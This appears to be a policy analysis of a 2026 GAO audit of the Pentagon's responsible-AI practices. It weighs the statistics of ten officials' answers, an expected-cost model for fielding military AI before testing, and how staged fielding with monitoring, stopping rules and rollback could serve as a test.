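A second audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* of 14 October 2026, contains the survey of ten officials about the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines. Pentagon officials told GAO that the department had 378 uses of AI as of February. The ten cases included automatic target recognition and AI agents. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* calls them "selected", which suggests that GAO did not draw them at random.

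KJZZ reports the ten officials' answers. Even if these answers had been a random sample, they would support only weak conclusions about all 378 uses, as the last column below shows.

| Answer | Officials | 95% interval for a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Team had identified risks in operational use | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Requirements did not align with the guidelines | 4 of 10 | 12–74% |
| Did not know whether continuous monitoring would follow | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

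Because GAO selected the cases, even these wide intervals do not apply to the department as a whole. The survey does show that on at least three projects, an official did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. That is a problem for a strategy that relies on field use to reveal faults. However, some of the projects were at an early stage, and "don't know" may mean that a colleague had the plan.

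Every military system carries some risk in operation, so the teams of the six officials who reported risks may have looked harder than the others, and their projects were not necessarily the worst. GAO could learn more by asking each project for its written monitoring plan and the name of the person who reads the results. Doing this for 40 randomly chosen projects would let it estimate the share with a working plan to within about 15 percentage points.

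Other findings in the audit do not depend on the ten cases. Military Times reports that the council where Pentagon officials discuss responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that 29 of the department's 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April 2026. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the shortage of staff. It had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after GAO published its report.

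### How soon would anyone notice a fault?

Whether to field a system before testing it depends largely on how quickly users would discover a fault. In an example with invented numbers, planners give a program that warns of approaching drones an 80% chance of working in a new theatre. It would prevent 10 casualties a month if it worked, but cause 20 extra if it didn't, because soldiers would rely on it and stop watching the sky.

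A one-month test that is certain to find the fault would lead to an expected 0.8 × 10 = 8 casualties that a working program would have prevented during that month. Fielding the program at once would lead to an expected 0.2 × 20 = 4 casualties for every month that the fault goes unnoticed. Fielding first is therefore better only if users would notice the fault in less than two months.

A test on the wrong inputs is worth less. If the test would find the fault only half the time, the break-even point doubles to four months. In general, fielding first has the lower expected cost when

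s(1 − p)hd < pbt,

where p is the chance that the program works, b its monthly benefit if it does, h its monthly harm if it doesn't, t the length of the test in months, s the chance that the test finds the fault, and d the number of months before users notice it.

Hegseth's case is strong when d is short. Sailors notice at once when a drone boat stops, and a bilingual officer will soon catch a bad translation. His case is much weaker for a detector that misses camouflaged vehicles, or a program that scores people whom nobody investigates independently. The target database behind the strike on the school in Minab had apparently been wrong for about ten years. An independent test might have missed that error too, unless the testers had checked entries against recent pictures.

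The Pentagon can shorten d by employing people to check what its systems do in service. The staff cuts and gaps in monitoring are likely to lengthen d, so they weaken the strongest argument for fielding systems quickly.

### What staged fielding needs to count as a test

In staged fielding, a force gives new software to a few units and extends it to others if the results are good. The operational test office, DOT&E, plans steps in this direction. It said in its March 2026 annual report that it would try to use data from units operating early versions of a system, and would work with industry to build diagnostics into software. But a staged release works as a test only if someone plans it that way.

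Testers should choose a small first group at random from the kinds of unit that will eventually use the software. Volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts who forgive its faults or work around them. Similar units should keep the old version for comparison, because changes in the weather or the enemy can also affect results. In the drone-warning example, expected casualties would be 7.6 if a tenth of the force used the program for a month, compared with 8 for the one-month test, and the program would be tested on real inputs.

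The software has to record each input and output, its own version, and what the user did next. Evaluators who work for neither the developer nor the project's leader should then establish the ground truth for a random sample of cases, including cases where the software raised no alert. They can use a drift alarm to decide when to check more cases, but not as a substitute for checking.

The testers should write the stopping rules before the release. Suppose the old version of a vehicle detector finds 80% of vehicles, and evaluators check 50 vehicles a week. A new version that is equally good will still miss 16 or more by chance in about 3% of weeks. If the rule is to stop at 16 misses, that version has a 27% chance of being stopped within ten weeks. Raising the limit to 18 reduces that chance to 6%. If the new version finds only 60% of vehicles, it would still be stopped within two weeks 94%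 of the time under the higher limit. These figures treat the vehicles as independent, and false stops would be more common if many came from one convoy. For some errors, such as marking an ambulance as a target, a single case should be enough to stop the release.

Units should also be able to return to the earlier version, so they should keep it installed, practise switching to it and know who can order the switch. This is harder with a language model that runs on a supplier's computers, because the supplier may retire the old model. The contract would have to require the supplier to keep it available until the trial ends.

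Staged fielding can meet the 30-day aim if only the first group has to receive a model by then. After a two-week trial, other units could have the model 44 days after its release. A ten-week trial would make them wait 100 days, and if the supplier issues a new model every three months, the next one would already be out. Hegseth objects to using models that are months old, so he would probably prefer the shorter trial. A two-week trial may be enough to find common faults in summaries or translations, but it is unlikely to reveal rare failures or show how the model performs in a crisis.

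Even a small group of users can do irreversible harm with software that helps to choose targets. The first stage could instead run the new version alongside the old one, recording the new version's answers without showing them to anyone who might act on them. Evaluators would get real inputs at little risk, but they would not learn whether officers can recognise the new version's mistakes. They could test that in an exercise by giving officers the recorded cases, including some of the software's wrong answers.
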